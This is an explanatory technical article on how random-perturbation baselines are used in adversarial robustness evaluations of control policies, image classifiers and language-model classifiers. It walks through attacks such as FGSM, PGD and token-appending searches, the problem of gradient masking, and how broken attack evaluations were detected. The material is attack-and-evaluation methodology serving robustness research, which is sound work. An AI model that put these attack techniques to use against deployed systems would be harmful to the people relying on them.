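# Random-Perturbation Baselines in Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of Policies and Language Models

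## What a robustness claim says

In machine learning, a robustness evaluation measures how much worse a trained system performs when its input changes slightly, for example when a sensor's readings shift or an email gains a few words. Some evaluators search for the most damaging alteration, which is called an attack, and others draw alterations at random. The drop in performance under random alterations is a random baseline. Without a baseline from alterations of the same size and kind, a reader can't tell how much of a large drop under attack came from the choice of alteration and how much from disturbing the input at all.

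Two sorts of system matter here: policies, which control something, and language models, which process text.

### Policies, language models and their scores

A policy is a learned function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The agent may be a walking robot or a player of a video game. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a list of joint angles or a screen image, which may reveal only part of the true state of the world. The policy turns the observation into an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent collects a numerical reward. A run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over the episode is the return. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write it in a slightly more general form,

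$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where τ is the sequence of states and actions in the episode, r_t the reward at step t, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1 the formula gives the plain total.

Perturbing an observation doesn't change the state of the world, so a robot's leg stays where it was even when the sensor reading is wrong. Schott and colleagues point out that such a perturbation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's action. When it does, the damage can compound, because one wrong action may put the agent in a state it would otherwise never have visited. The natural measure of harm to a policy is therefore the drop in return over whole episodes. Evaluators average this drop over several episodes because both the policy and the world may behave randomly.

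A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position it outputs a score for every possible next token. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, replaced the final layer, which produces these scores, with one that outputs a label. They then trained each model further on 20,000 labelled examples of a task such as telling spam from ordinary email. The resulting classifier is easier to evaluate than a chatbot because its answer is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge whether a paragraph of free text counts as a failure.

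The usual score for classifiers is the attack success rate, the share of correctly labeled inputs that the classifier labels wrongly after the perturbation. If a filter gets 180 of 200 emails right and the perturbation flips 45 of those, the rate is 25%. The other 20 emails are excluded because, as Howe and colleagues note, a mistake on them could reflect lack of skill as easily as lack of robustness. The score also assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged, so that spam with ten nonsense tokens at the end is still spam. Studies don't all use the term this way. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that some studies count a success only if a single attempt works, while others count one if any of several hundred attempts works.

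### Average harm and worst-case harm

The perturbation set, Δ, contains every change to the input that an evaluation permits, such as moving each sensor reading by at most ε or appending ten tokens. For numerical inputs, evaluators usually define the set by limiting a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a limit on it lets every reading shift a little. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so a limit on it allows a large shift in a few readings. For text, the set is finite but enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 ways to append ten tokens.

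A robustness claim needs to name the set of perturbations it covers, because a result for one set may not hold for another. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated ten image classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of models defended against attack, and compared the usual ℓ∞ test with a test on several norms. Measured robustness fell by 12.3 percentage points on average over the norms and by 23.5 points in the worst case. Models trained against ℓ∞ changes were consistently weakest against ℓ1 changes.

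Given a set, there are two quite different ways to sum up the harm. Let f be the model, x an input, y the correct output and ℓ a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write down both. Average-case harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

and worst-case harm is

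$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Both formulas average over inputs. For each input, the average-case formula takes the expected loss over perturbations δ drawn from Δ, while the worst-case formula takes the loss from the most damaging perturbation in Δ. Subtracting the loss on the unperturbed input from each gives the extra loss and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Unlike the maximum, the average requires a probability distribution r over Δ. Uniform is a common choice, but others are possible, so two evaluators using the same set can report different averages without either having made a mistake.

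The contrast is sharpest when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a given input, average-case harm is the probability that a random draw fools the model, and worst-case harm is 1 if any member of the set fools it. A model can therefore have an average-case harm of one in a billion and a worst-case harm of 1. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that a million random tests of a system that fails one time in a billion have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A few hundred or a few thousand draws are usually enough to estimate an average, but no comparable number is enough for a maximum, because sampling may practically never hit the draw that produces it.

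So evaluators search for it. An adversarial attack uses information about the model to look for the perturbation in the set that does most harm. Whatever it finds is a member of Δ, and the loss at one member can't exceed the largest loss over all members:

$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta_{\text{attack}}),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality, so an attack gives a lower bound on worst-case harm and never, by itself, an upper one. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed attack may mean either that no harmful perturbation exists or that the attack missed it. A miss can happen because of gradient masking, where a model has harmful perturbations but its gradients are useless for finding them.

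The gap between the measured lower bound and the worst-case harm can span most of the scale. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) retested published defences for image classifiers with a stronger search. One defence, PixelDefend, fell from 75% accuracy under the attacks in its original evaluation to less than 10% under the new one. Another, which cleans the image before classifying it, fell from 75% to zero. The stronger search raised the lower bound on harm, while the defences and their worst-case harm stayed the same.

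Some work instead fixes the failure and measures the smallest change that can cause it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that flips the label, and gives a separate definition for uniform random noise. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on that smallest size, just as an attack at a fixed perturbation size gives only an upper bound on robustness.

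### How a perturbation came about

The three kinds of perturbation are distinguished by how they arise, not by appearance. A random perturbation is drawn from the set without using any information about the model. An adversarial perturbation comes from a procedure that uses such information to do harm. Natural noise consists of errors that arise in use without anyone choosing them to cause failure, such as typing mistakes or sensor drift. Carlini and colleagues likewise define adversarial examples by their purpose, as inputs that someone has made specifically to force errors. The same change to an input could belong to any of the three kinds, depending on its history, which makes some cases awkward to classify.

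Suppose an attacker tries many one-letter typos against a spam filter and keeps the one that makes the filter fail. Any hurried typist could have made that typo, but the perturbation is still adversarial because the attacker used the filter's outputs to choose it. The naturalness of the candidates is a property of the perturbation set. The attacker's success doesn't show how often ordinary typists would defeat the filter, which is an average over the typos people actually make.

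Random strings are harder to categorize when the model's answers determine which one ends the search. Howe and colleagues include a baseline called RandomToken, which appends ten tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and checks the classifier's answer. If the answer is still right, it draws ten new tokens, repeating until the classifier errs or it reaches a limit on model calls. Each string is drawn at random, but the classifier's answers determine when the search stops. If each draw independently fools the classifier with probability p, at least one of k draws does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1% and k = 300, that is 95%. Both figures correctly describe the same classifier, but a reader who confused them would be off by a factor of 95.

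Under the definitions above, redrawing random perturbations until one works is a search, and so a weak adversarial attack. A random baseline in the strict sense counts every draw, including the harmless ones. Even a weak search can be effective. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) reports that strongly altering one randomly selected pixel often fooled classifiers of low-resolution images within a few trials. The number of draws needed for a fair comparison depends on the search budget, which is the number of model calls, gradient computations or other operations that the evaluator allows.

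Suppose a robot's gyroscope fails and happens to give the same false reading that a perfect attacker would have chosen. The harm equals the worst case, but the perturbation is natural noise because nobody chose it. Schott and colleagues list sensor tampering by an attacker and unexpected sensor failure as two causes of the same kind of altered observation, and the policy cannot respond differently to identical readings. Worst-case harm therefore depends on the model and the perturbation set, while the way a perturbation is chosen affects only how likely that harm is to occur. Worst-case evaluation can be worthwhile even where no attacker exists, because a true upper bound on the harm also covers accidents that fall inside the set. Finding out how often accidents come near that bound requires data on real errors.

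One drawback of defining the kinds of perturbation by how they were produced is that an investigator who has only a crashed robot's log may be unable to tell which kind caused the crash. An evaluator mostly avoids this problem, having run the procedure and being able to describe it.

### From image classifiers to policies

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that imperceptible changes could make image classifiers err. They also compared these changes with random noise. Noise that left handwritten digits hardly readable still allowed 51% accuracy, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations"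 and introduced a fast way to compute them, the fast gradient sign method. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the method to trained policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They presented their work as the first to attack a policy at test time, though *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) credits Behzadan and Munir with a demonstration that same year. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently attacked a policy for the game Pong and compared the attack with random noise.

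Huang and colleagues attacked policies trained on four Atari games with three algorithms. Each policy took as input the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack perturbed this input to make the policy less likely to choose its top-ranked action, and the score was the undiscounted return, averaged over ten episodes. In many cases, a perturbation of ε = 0.001 under the ℓ∞ norm cut the return by half or more. Storing the image at the usual 8 bits per pixel would erase a change that small, because neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.004 apart.

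They also ran ℓ1 attacks with a matching total of ε times the 28,224 numbers in the input, or about 28, enough to turn 28 of those numbers from black to white. At equal ε, these attacks did the most damage. In Pong, the attack painted a fake ball below the real one. Even these losses are only lower bounds on the damage the allowed perturbations could do, because each perturbation targeted the next action and not the final score. The published results include no run with random noise of the same size, so they show that the policies were fragile but not how much of the damage came from using the gradient rather than from disturbing the input at all.

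*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attack by its knowledge of the model, the constraints on it and its computational effort. A complete robustness claim also includes the score. For example, the mean return over 50 episodes falls by 30% (the measure) when every sensor reading may change by at most 0.05 (the set) and an attack with full access to the policy picks the changes (the chooser), using at most 100 gradient computations per time step (the budget).

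## What a comparison with random perturbation can show

Evaluators compare attacks with random perturbations to find out whether triggering a weakness requires a deliberate attack, to check that an attack works, and to judge whether training on attacks made a model more robust. Each use relies on different reasoning and faces a serious objection.

### The choice and the disturbance

Suppose an attack on a robot's sensor readings cuts the return from 1,000 to 500. The attack has disturbed the readings, and it has also picked the disturbance with the policy in view. The argument for a baseline separates the two:

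1. The harm under attack may come from disturbing the input by that amount, from the choice of disturbance, or from both.
2. A matched control, which is a random perturbation with the same size, positions and type of edit, disturbs the input just as much but without the choice.
3. Any harm beyond that of the matched control therefore comes from the choice.
4. If there is no such extra harm, the experiment gives no evidence of a directed weakness, meaning one that shows only when somebody aims at it.

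Suppose an attack lowers a policy's return from 1000 to 500. If matched random changes lower it to 950, then 450 of the 500 lost points come from the attacker's choice of perturbation. If they lower it to 520, the choice accounts for only 20 points, which suggests that the policy can't work with readings that far off, whatever caused the error.

One objection is that the argument divides a single defect into two. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presents experimental and theoretical evidence that an image classifier's errors under random noise and its adversarial examples are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. The defect can be pictured as a region of altered images, near the original, that the classifier gets wrong. Random noise sometimes produces an image in that region, while an attack searches for the point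 in it nearest the original. On this view, the word "directed" does not describe a separate flaw.

Random perturbations and attacks do harm through a common cause, but the harms needn't be equally large, because a competent attacker can reach a region that random noise almost never hits. When the input has thousands of values, the region can easily be that small, for geometric reasons. Calling a weakness directed is therefore a claim about how rare the harmful perturbations are, which the random baseline estimates.

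### Noise against gradients in Pong

Kos and Song ran this comparison on one policy for the game Pong. Its input was the screen as a 42 by 42 grid of brightness values. They trained the policy on the ordinary game until it played optimally for a number of episodes, then perturbed every frame with either an attack or random noise. The attack used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with ε set to 0.001 or 0.005, to push the policy away from its highest-ranked action. The noise came from Unif(0, β), the uniform distribution between 0 and β, with β set to 0.02 or 0.05.

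Noise had little effect on the score at β = 0.02 but severely reduced it at β = 0.05. The gradient attack succeeded with much smaller perturbations. Kos and Song describe its advantage as "an order of magnitude" in one place and "orders of magnitude" in another.

Their noise isn't a matched control, though. Draws from Unif(0, β) are never negative, so the noise can only brighten the image, whereas FGSM moves each pixel up or down by ε depending on the gradient. The noise brightens the image by β/2 on average, and varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of β/√12. The two perturbations also differ in size.

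| Perturbation | Largest change to a pixel | Average brightening | Grain (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 0.001 | between −0.001 and 0.001 | at most 0.001 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 0.005 | between −0.005 and 0.005 | at most 0.005 |
| Noise, β = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.0058 |
| Noise, β = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0144 |

The main finding holds despite the mismatch. The weaker noise did little harm even though its grain alone was larger than the stronger attack's. The brightening could explain this result only if it protected the policy from the grain, which seems unlikely. So the choice of perturbation mattered a great deal for this policy.

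At β = 0.05, the harm may have come from the random variation between pixels or from a screen brighter than any in the policy's training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much symmetric noise the policy could tolerate, so the ratio of that amount to ε can't be reliably estimated from it. Changing every pixel by ε with a random sign would have been a better control and would have taken no more compute.

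The same paper includes a more closely matched comparison on a different question, when to attack. Kos and Song kept FGSM at ε = 0.001 but perturbed only some frames. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, wasn't particularly effective. Perturbing only when the policy's own estimate of future reward passed a threshold, about 120 times per episode, was very effective. The method and size were the same and the counts were nearly equal, which leaves timing as the explanation for the difference.

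The control also differs from the attack in how the perturbed frames are spaced. A schedule of every tenth frame never disturbs two frames in a row, while frames with a high estimate probably come in runs, and several bad moves in succession may lose a point that isolated ones would not. This would fit another of their results, that computing a perturbation every tenth frame and leaving it in place in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. A control that perturbed runs of the same lengths, starting at random moments, would separate the effect of timing from the effect of clustering.

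### Checking that the attack works

In Pong the attack succeeded. When an attack fails, a comparison with random search helps to decide whether to credit the model or blame the attack:

1. An attack with full access to a model can do anything random search can do, since it is free to ignore the access and sample.
2. With comparable effort, a working attack should therefore find harmful perturbations for at least as many inputs as random search does, and usually for many more.
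3. An attack that does no better is probably failing to use what it knows about the model.
4. Surviving such an attack is no evidence of robustness.

A common reason for the failure is gradient masking, in which a defense hides harmful perturbations from the attack without removing them. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard strong attack, works like FGSM but takes many small steps, pulling the result back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. If a filter in front of the classifier rounds each pixel to one of sixteen brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to move in. A somewhat larger change can still push pixels over a rounding boundary and fool the classifier.

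Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three mechanisms in defences whose design inevitably masks gradients. Some defences contain a step with no usable derivative, like the rounding filter, or make the computation numerically unstable. Others randomise the input or the network, so a single run gives a poor estimate of the gradient. A third group evaluates a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next evaluation, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

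Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with full access, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. When a defence included a step that only cleaned up the image, they ran the defence as designed but computed the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged, which is roughly true. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The repaired attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the seven, tested without additional adversarial training, had 0% accuracy under attack.

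An evaluator who hasn't yet found a better attack needs cheaper warnings, and Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack beats an attack that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it.
- An attack with no limit on size still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points in the perturbation set finds failures that the gradient attack misses.
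- A larger size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case, the attack does no better when given more information, more steps or a larger perturbation limit. The paper acknowledges that its list may not cover every case of masking. Its conclusion about the seven defences is based on the new attacks that broke them, not on random sampling.

Carlini and colleagues give specific instructions for the random-sampling item. One version tries at least 10,000 draws of noise for each input and checks that they succeed less often than the attack with full access. Another uses about a hundred inputs and a few hundred thousand samples for each. It starts far from the original input and, after every success, tries only smaller changes. Because this second version uses the model's answers to choose later samples, it is a weak attack rather than a random baseline.

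For gradient-free attacks in general, Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing results input by input as well as on average, and the advice also suits random search. Suppose an attack fools a model on 60% of inputs and random search does so on 20%. If half of random search's successes are on inputs where the attack failed, something is wrong with the attack, despite its higher average. Carlini and colleagues list the random-noise check among special cases that many evaluations can do without, and describe their whole checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

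If random search finds a failure that an attack missed, the attack is deficient. If random search finds no failure, that doesn't show the attack is adequate, because the harmful region may be too small for that many draws to hit.

A more serious objection is that an attack may tie with random search because of the model, not because the attack is weak. Both will find nothing if the model is robust, and both will succeed everywhere if almost any change fools it. Counting every tie against the attack therefore seems to mean rejecting good defences along with bad evaluations, since a good defence makes the model robust. Evaluators can resolve this by testing the attack on a model that certainly has a failure to find.

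### Planting a failure

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*) build such a model from the defended one, separately for each test input. They sample some points around the input that are well inside the perturbation set, and one or more on its edge, at distance ε. They then keep every layer except the last, and train a new final layer to answer 0 for the clean input and the inner points, and 1 for the edge points. If the layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, they skip the input. Otherwise, moving the input to any of the sampled edge points is permitted and flips the answer, so a harmful perturbation certainly exists.

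The evaluator then runs the original attack on the altered model. The test score is the attack's success rate over many inputs, and Zimmermann and colleagues require it to be at least 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many samples as the attack makes calls to the model, because a high score means little if random sampling does nearly as well. The evaluator can make the planted failure harder to find by adding inner points or by moving the decision boundary closer to the edge points. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version, easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and then comparing the attack's success rate with that of random search. The attack is performing poorly if its success rate is not much higher.

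The test flagged the original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences. One attack scored 0.04, meaning that in 96% of cases it missed a failure known to exist. A programming error had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Freezing that part and increasing the gradient steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's measured accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. Another evaluation used an attack that ignored the defence's detector for suspicious inputs. Attacking the classifier and detector together reduced measured robustness from 99% to below 12%.

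Two evaluations passed the test when they should have failed. In one, random search succeeded on more than 75% of inputs, and the experimenters couldn't lower that rate. The planted failures were so easy to find that passing the test was not evidence of a strong attack, and without the random-search rate this would have gone unnoticed. The other evaluation used a sound attack but directed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected a mistake. The test can't catch that error, because the altered model always labels the clean input correctly.

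Planting a failure answers the objection about ties, because the perturbation set is then known to contain a failure for the attack to find. A low score still shows only that an attack could be stronger, not that it is useless, since four of the improved attacks also failed the test but broke the defences they targeted. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the evaluation of a defence to a proof. A mistake in a proof leaves the theorem unproved, though it may still be true. Similarly, a defence that has survived only a broken attack may still be robust, but the evaluation hasn't shown that it is.

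### Training on attacks and training on noise

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to a model's training data. The model may train for longer, and it sees more varied inputs, with the extra ones chosen to defeat it. Training on random perturbations of the same size provides the extra training and variety, but with inputs that are not chosen to defeat the model. The robustness gained from adversarial training can therefore be credited to the attacks only if the attack-trained model withstands attacks better than the noise-trained one. If the two do equally well, noise is the better method because it needs no attack computation.

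Goodfellow and colleagues ran this control on a classifier of handwritten digits, with FGSM at ε = 0.25. Without special training, the classifier got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. Training on FGSM images cut the error to 17.9%. Training on images in which every pixel had moved by ε in a random direction left the error at 86.2%, and training on noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε left it at 90.4%. The first kind of noise is close to an ideal matched control, since each pixel moves as far as under the attack and only the signs differ. They argue that it fails because noise with zero mean has, on average, no component along any particular direction, including the harmful one, so many noisy images are no harder than the originals and some are easier.

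The test used the same attack as the training, which is an obvious weakness in this result. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the attack used in training, for example by masking its gradients, and that weak forms of adversarial training can defeat FGSM in this way. The noise-trained model might therefore do worse only because its gradients are still useful to the attacker.

The remedy is to score both models with a stronger attack that neither has trained on, and to check whether masking weakens that attack on either model. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in a model adversarially trained with PGD, which kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small colour images. But they were testing for masking, so their result doesn't show how much of that accuracy training on random noise would have achieved.

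Kos and Song retrained their Pong policy either on noise (β = 0.05 or 0.1) or on FGSM perturbations (ε = 0.001 or 0.005), then tested it under FGSM with ε up to 0.01. Large enough perturbations of either kind made the policy more resistant to the attack, though they conclude only that retraining on FGSM "may be more effective". The noise did far better here than it had on the digits, and its size is a likely reason. At β = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.029, nearly six times the larger ε used in retraining, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues kept noise and attack at the same size. The Pong result shows that large noise can give some protection from small attacks, but not that the two methods work equally well when their perturbations are the same size.

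There is also reason to suspect masking. Kos and Song mapped which action the policy chose as they altered a single frame in two directions. They found small regions of different actions, which retraining seemed to break up further. With regions this small, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the policy's choice a short distance away, so a one-step attack could fail even when harmful perturbations remained nearby. They note that the retrained policies may still be vulnerable to slower attacks based on optimisation.

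They also report that policies retrained on FGSM resisted perturbations much larger or smaller than those in their training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found instead that agents trained at one attack size were robust at that size but transferred poorly to much smaller or larger ones, while agents trained on randomly drawn sizes were robust over a wider range. That experiment randomized only the attack's size and still used the gradient to set its direction, so it offers no comparison with noise training.

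### What practice has kept

In recent work, researchers have been more consistent about suspecting masked gradients than about using a random baseline. That suspicion is still warranted, even for models without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that became so confident after ordinary training that limited numerical precision made their gradients come out as zero. Using a different loss function overcame the problem.

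Evaluators now often look for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack instead of blind sampling. *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, uses one such attack together with transfer attacks, which are perturbations made for one model and tried on another. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) cites the advice of Carlini and colleagues and uses SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. SPSA did worse than PGD on every type of model but one, and the paper concludes that only that one masks its gradients. The evidence that this type masks its gradients is stronger than the evidence that the others don't. With 16 or 32 samples per estimate, SPSA could do worse than PGD because it is weak, even if PGD also missed adversarial examples.

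Replacing random sampling with a stronger search is reasonable if gradient masking is the only concern, since the stronger search misses fewer successful perturbations. But its success rate doesn't measure what a random perturbation would do, so it can't be used to separate the effect of choosing the perturbation from the effect of perturbing the input at all.

Some checks are even less thorough. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues that masking does not explain its results because transfer attacks had no effect while attacks with full access had a large one. It leaves attacks that query the model to future work. Zhang, Hu and Min (2025), in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, devote a separate part of their experiments to looking for obfuscated gradients. Omitting the random-noise check still draws criticism. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*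 (2024) lists the omission among the departures from recommended practice in the evaluation of a defence called SABRE.

Work on policies is less uniform, and *RoAd-RL* (2026) describes robustness evaluation in that field as fragmented, with inconsistent protocols. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains three kinds of attacker against each policy, runs each attack for 1,000 episodes and reports the lowest return of the three. This is a sound way to tighten a lower bound on worst-case harm, but the lowest return can't show how much of the harm came from how the perturbations were chosen. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does include a random test, on the grounds that random noise resembles sensor error and uses no information about the policy.

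Evaluation practice is less settled for language models. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial research on these models is making no progress and that its problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. *Auto-ART* finds no single procedure for handling gradient masking across deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

### Reading the four outcomes

An evaluator who runs both an attack and a matched random control can get one of four results. The table applies to a single perturbation set, score and threshold for harm (such as a 10% drop in return), all fixed in advance.

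| | The attack harms | The attack does not harm |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes harm | The model can't cope with changes of this size and kind. A directed weakness is shown only if the attack does clearly more harm than the control. | The model is not robust, and the attack missed failures that blind sampling finds. Masked gradients, a bug or a wrong objective are likely. |
| Random changes do not harm | Harmful perturbations exist but are rare among random draws. This is evidence of a directed weakness. | Neither method found a failure. The model may be robust, or both may have missed. A planted failure tests the attack; only a proof or an exhaustive search rules out harm. |

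A model can move from one cell of the table to another as the perturbation size changes. The Pong policy withstood noise at β = 0.02 but not at β = 0.05, so a stronger control would have shifted it from the bottom row to the top. The table should therefore give the perturbation size with each result, and results at several sizes are more informative than a result at one.

The top right cell is the strangest, but something like it can arise when the attack and the random noise are scored differently, even if the attack has no fault. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the robustness of a rival defence, DARRL, to attacks did not transfer well to random noise. Noise of size 0.05 occasionally changed the car's actions by more than 0.2 under DARRL, but never by more than 0.15 under the paper's own method. These changes are not crashes, and by the paper's own account they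 may have no severe consequences beyond an unpleasant ride. An attack can therefore fail to cause collisions while random noise disturbs the steering, and only a common score would show whether the attack had missed anything.

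## Why random and worst-case perturbations differ in effect

An attack can move every input in whichever direction does harm, whereas the effects of random changes to different inputs largely cancel out. The more inputs a model has, the more thoroughly they cancel. A linear score is the simplest example.

### A score that adds up its inputs

Suppose a model acts on the score s(x) = x₁ + … + x_d, the sum of its d inputs, and a perturbation can change each input by at most ε. The worst-case perturbation changes every input by ε in the same direction, which shifts the score by εd.

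Uniform noise moves each input by an independent amount between −ε and ε. Each amount has mean 0 and variance ε²/3. Variances of independent amounts add, so the shift in the score has variance dε²/3 and standard deviation ε√(d/3). The worst-case shift exceeds this typical shift by a factor of

$$\frac{\varepsilon d}{\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}}=\sqrt{3d}.$$

The table gives this factor for three common input sizes. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, Humanoid is a simulated human figure, and the Atari input is the stack of four frames that Huang and colleagues attacked.

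| Input | Number of inputs | Worst-case shift | Standard deviation, uniform noise | Ratio, uniform noise | Ratio, noise at ±ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 11ε | 1.9ε | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Humanoid (older versions) | 376 | 376ε | 11.2ε | 34 | 19 |
| Four 84 × 84 Atari frames | 28,224 | 28,224ε | 97ε | 291 | 168 |

Part of the gap comes from the size of the perturbation rather than its direction. Uniform noise moves each input by ε/2 on average, while the attack always moves it by ε. A control that moves every input by exactly ε, with a random sign, gives the score a standard deviation of ε√d and lowers the ratio to √d. The last column therefore better measures how much the attacker gains by choosing the signs.

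Repeated random draws can find a perturbation much worse than the typical one a standard deviation describes, but in practice only when there are few inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded amounts, the chance that a draw reaches half the worst-case shift is at most e^(−d/8), where d is the number of inputs. For Humanoid's 376 inputs, that is less than one in 10^20, so blind sampling is hopeless. For Hopper's 11 inputs, uniform noise reaches half the worst-case shift about once in 600 draws, which makes blind sampling a workable search.

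These shifts do harm only if they push the score past a threshold. If the score starts a margin M above the threshold, the attack succeeds once ε reaches M/d. Uniform noise crosses the threshold in about 1% of draws once the standard deviation of the score shift reaches M/2.33, since a normal variable falls at least 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time. With 376 inputs, reaching that rate takes an ε about 14 times as large as the attack requires.

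Real models don't weight their inputs equally. With weights w₁, …, w_d, the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, and the ratio becomes

$$\sqrt{3n},\qquad n=\frac{\left(\sum_i |w_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here n acts as an effective number of inputs. It equals d when all weights have the same size and 1 when only one weight is nonzero. A policy that receives 28,224 brightness values but depends equally on only a hundred of them has a ratio of about 17 rather than 291. The ratios in the table are upper limits for linear scores with the given number of inputs.

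The cancelling also requires noise with a mean of zero. The noise that Kos and Song used on Pong averages β/2 per pixel, so it shifts the equal-weight score by βd/2 on average, which grows in proportion to d, as an attack's shift does. If half the weights were negative, this average shift would cancel out. The harm from off-centre noise therefore depends on the balance of the model's weights, which makes such noise awkward as a baseline.

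### Distance to the decision boundary

Neural networks aren't linear, but a similar ratio appears when a classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes, is nearly flat. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the smallest random and worst-case perturbations that change the label, measuring their size by the ℓ2 norm, or straight-line distance.

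If an input is at distance r from the decision boundary, the worst-case perturbation goes straight there and has length r. For the random perturbation, Fawzi and colleagues draw a random direction and move the input along it, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the movement perpendicular to it brings the input closer. In d dimensions, that part is typically about 1/√d of the distance travelled, so the random perturbation needs a length of about r√d. The factor √d is the same as for noise at ±ε, which has the same ℓ2 length as the attack.

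They also studied semi-random noise, a mixture of the two in which the attacker picks the best combination of m randomly drawn directions. The required length is then about r√(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long as the worst case. For a colour photograph with 150,000 input values, a purely random perturbation would need to be nearly 400 times as long. A modest amount of optimisation can therefore make otherwise harmless noise effective as an attack.

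For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at every point, on both sides. For a single random direction, this radius must be at least 5d times r, where d is the number of input values and r is the distance to the boundary. For an image with 3,072 input values, that is more than 15,000 times the distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the ratio may also hold for boundaries that curve more.

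Their experiments support the formula for the semi-random case. For four image classifiers, with m between d/100 and d, the average measured ratio was within 10% of √(d/m). The evidence for a single random direction is more limited, consisting mainly of the theory, one illustrated image, and two-dimensional slices in which the boundary looked flat except where the regions of several labels met.

### Estimating distance from errors under noise

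If the boundary is flat, an evaluator can work out its distance without running an attack. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal amount with standard deviation σ to every input. Its component perpendicular to the boundary is also normal with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. Ford and colleagues use this fact to relate the error rate under noise, μ, to the distance r:

$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

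where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 implies a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

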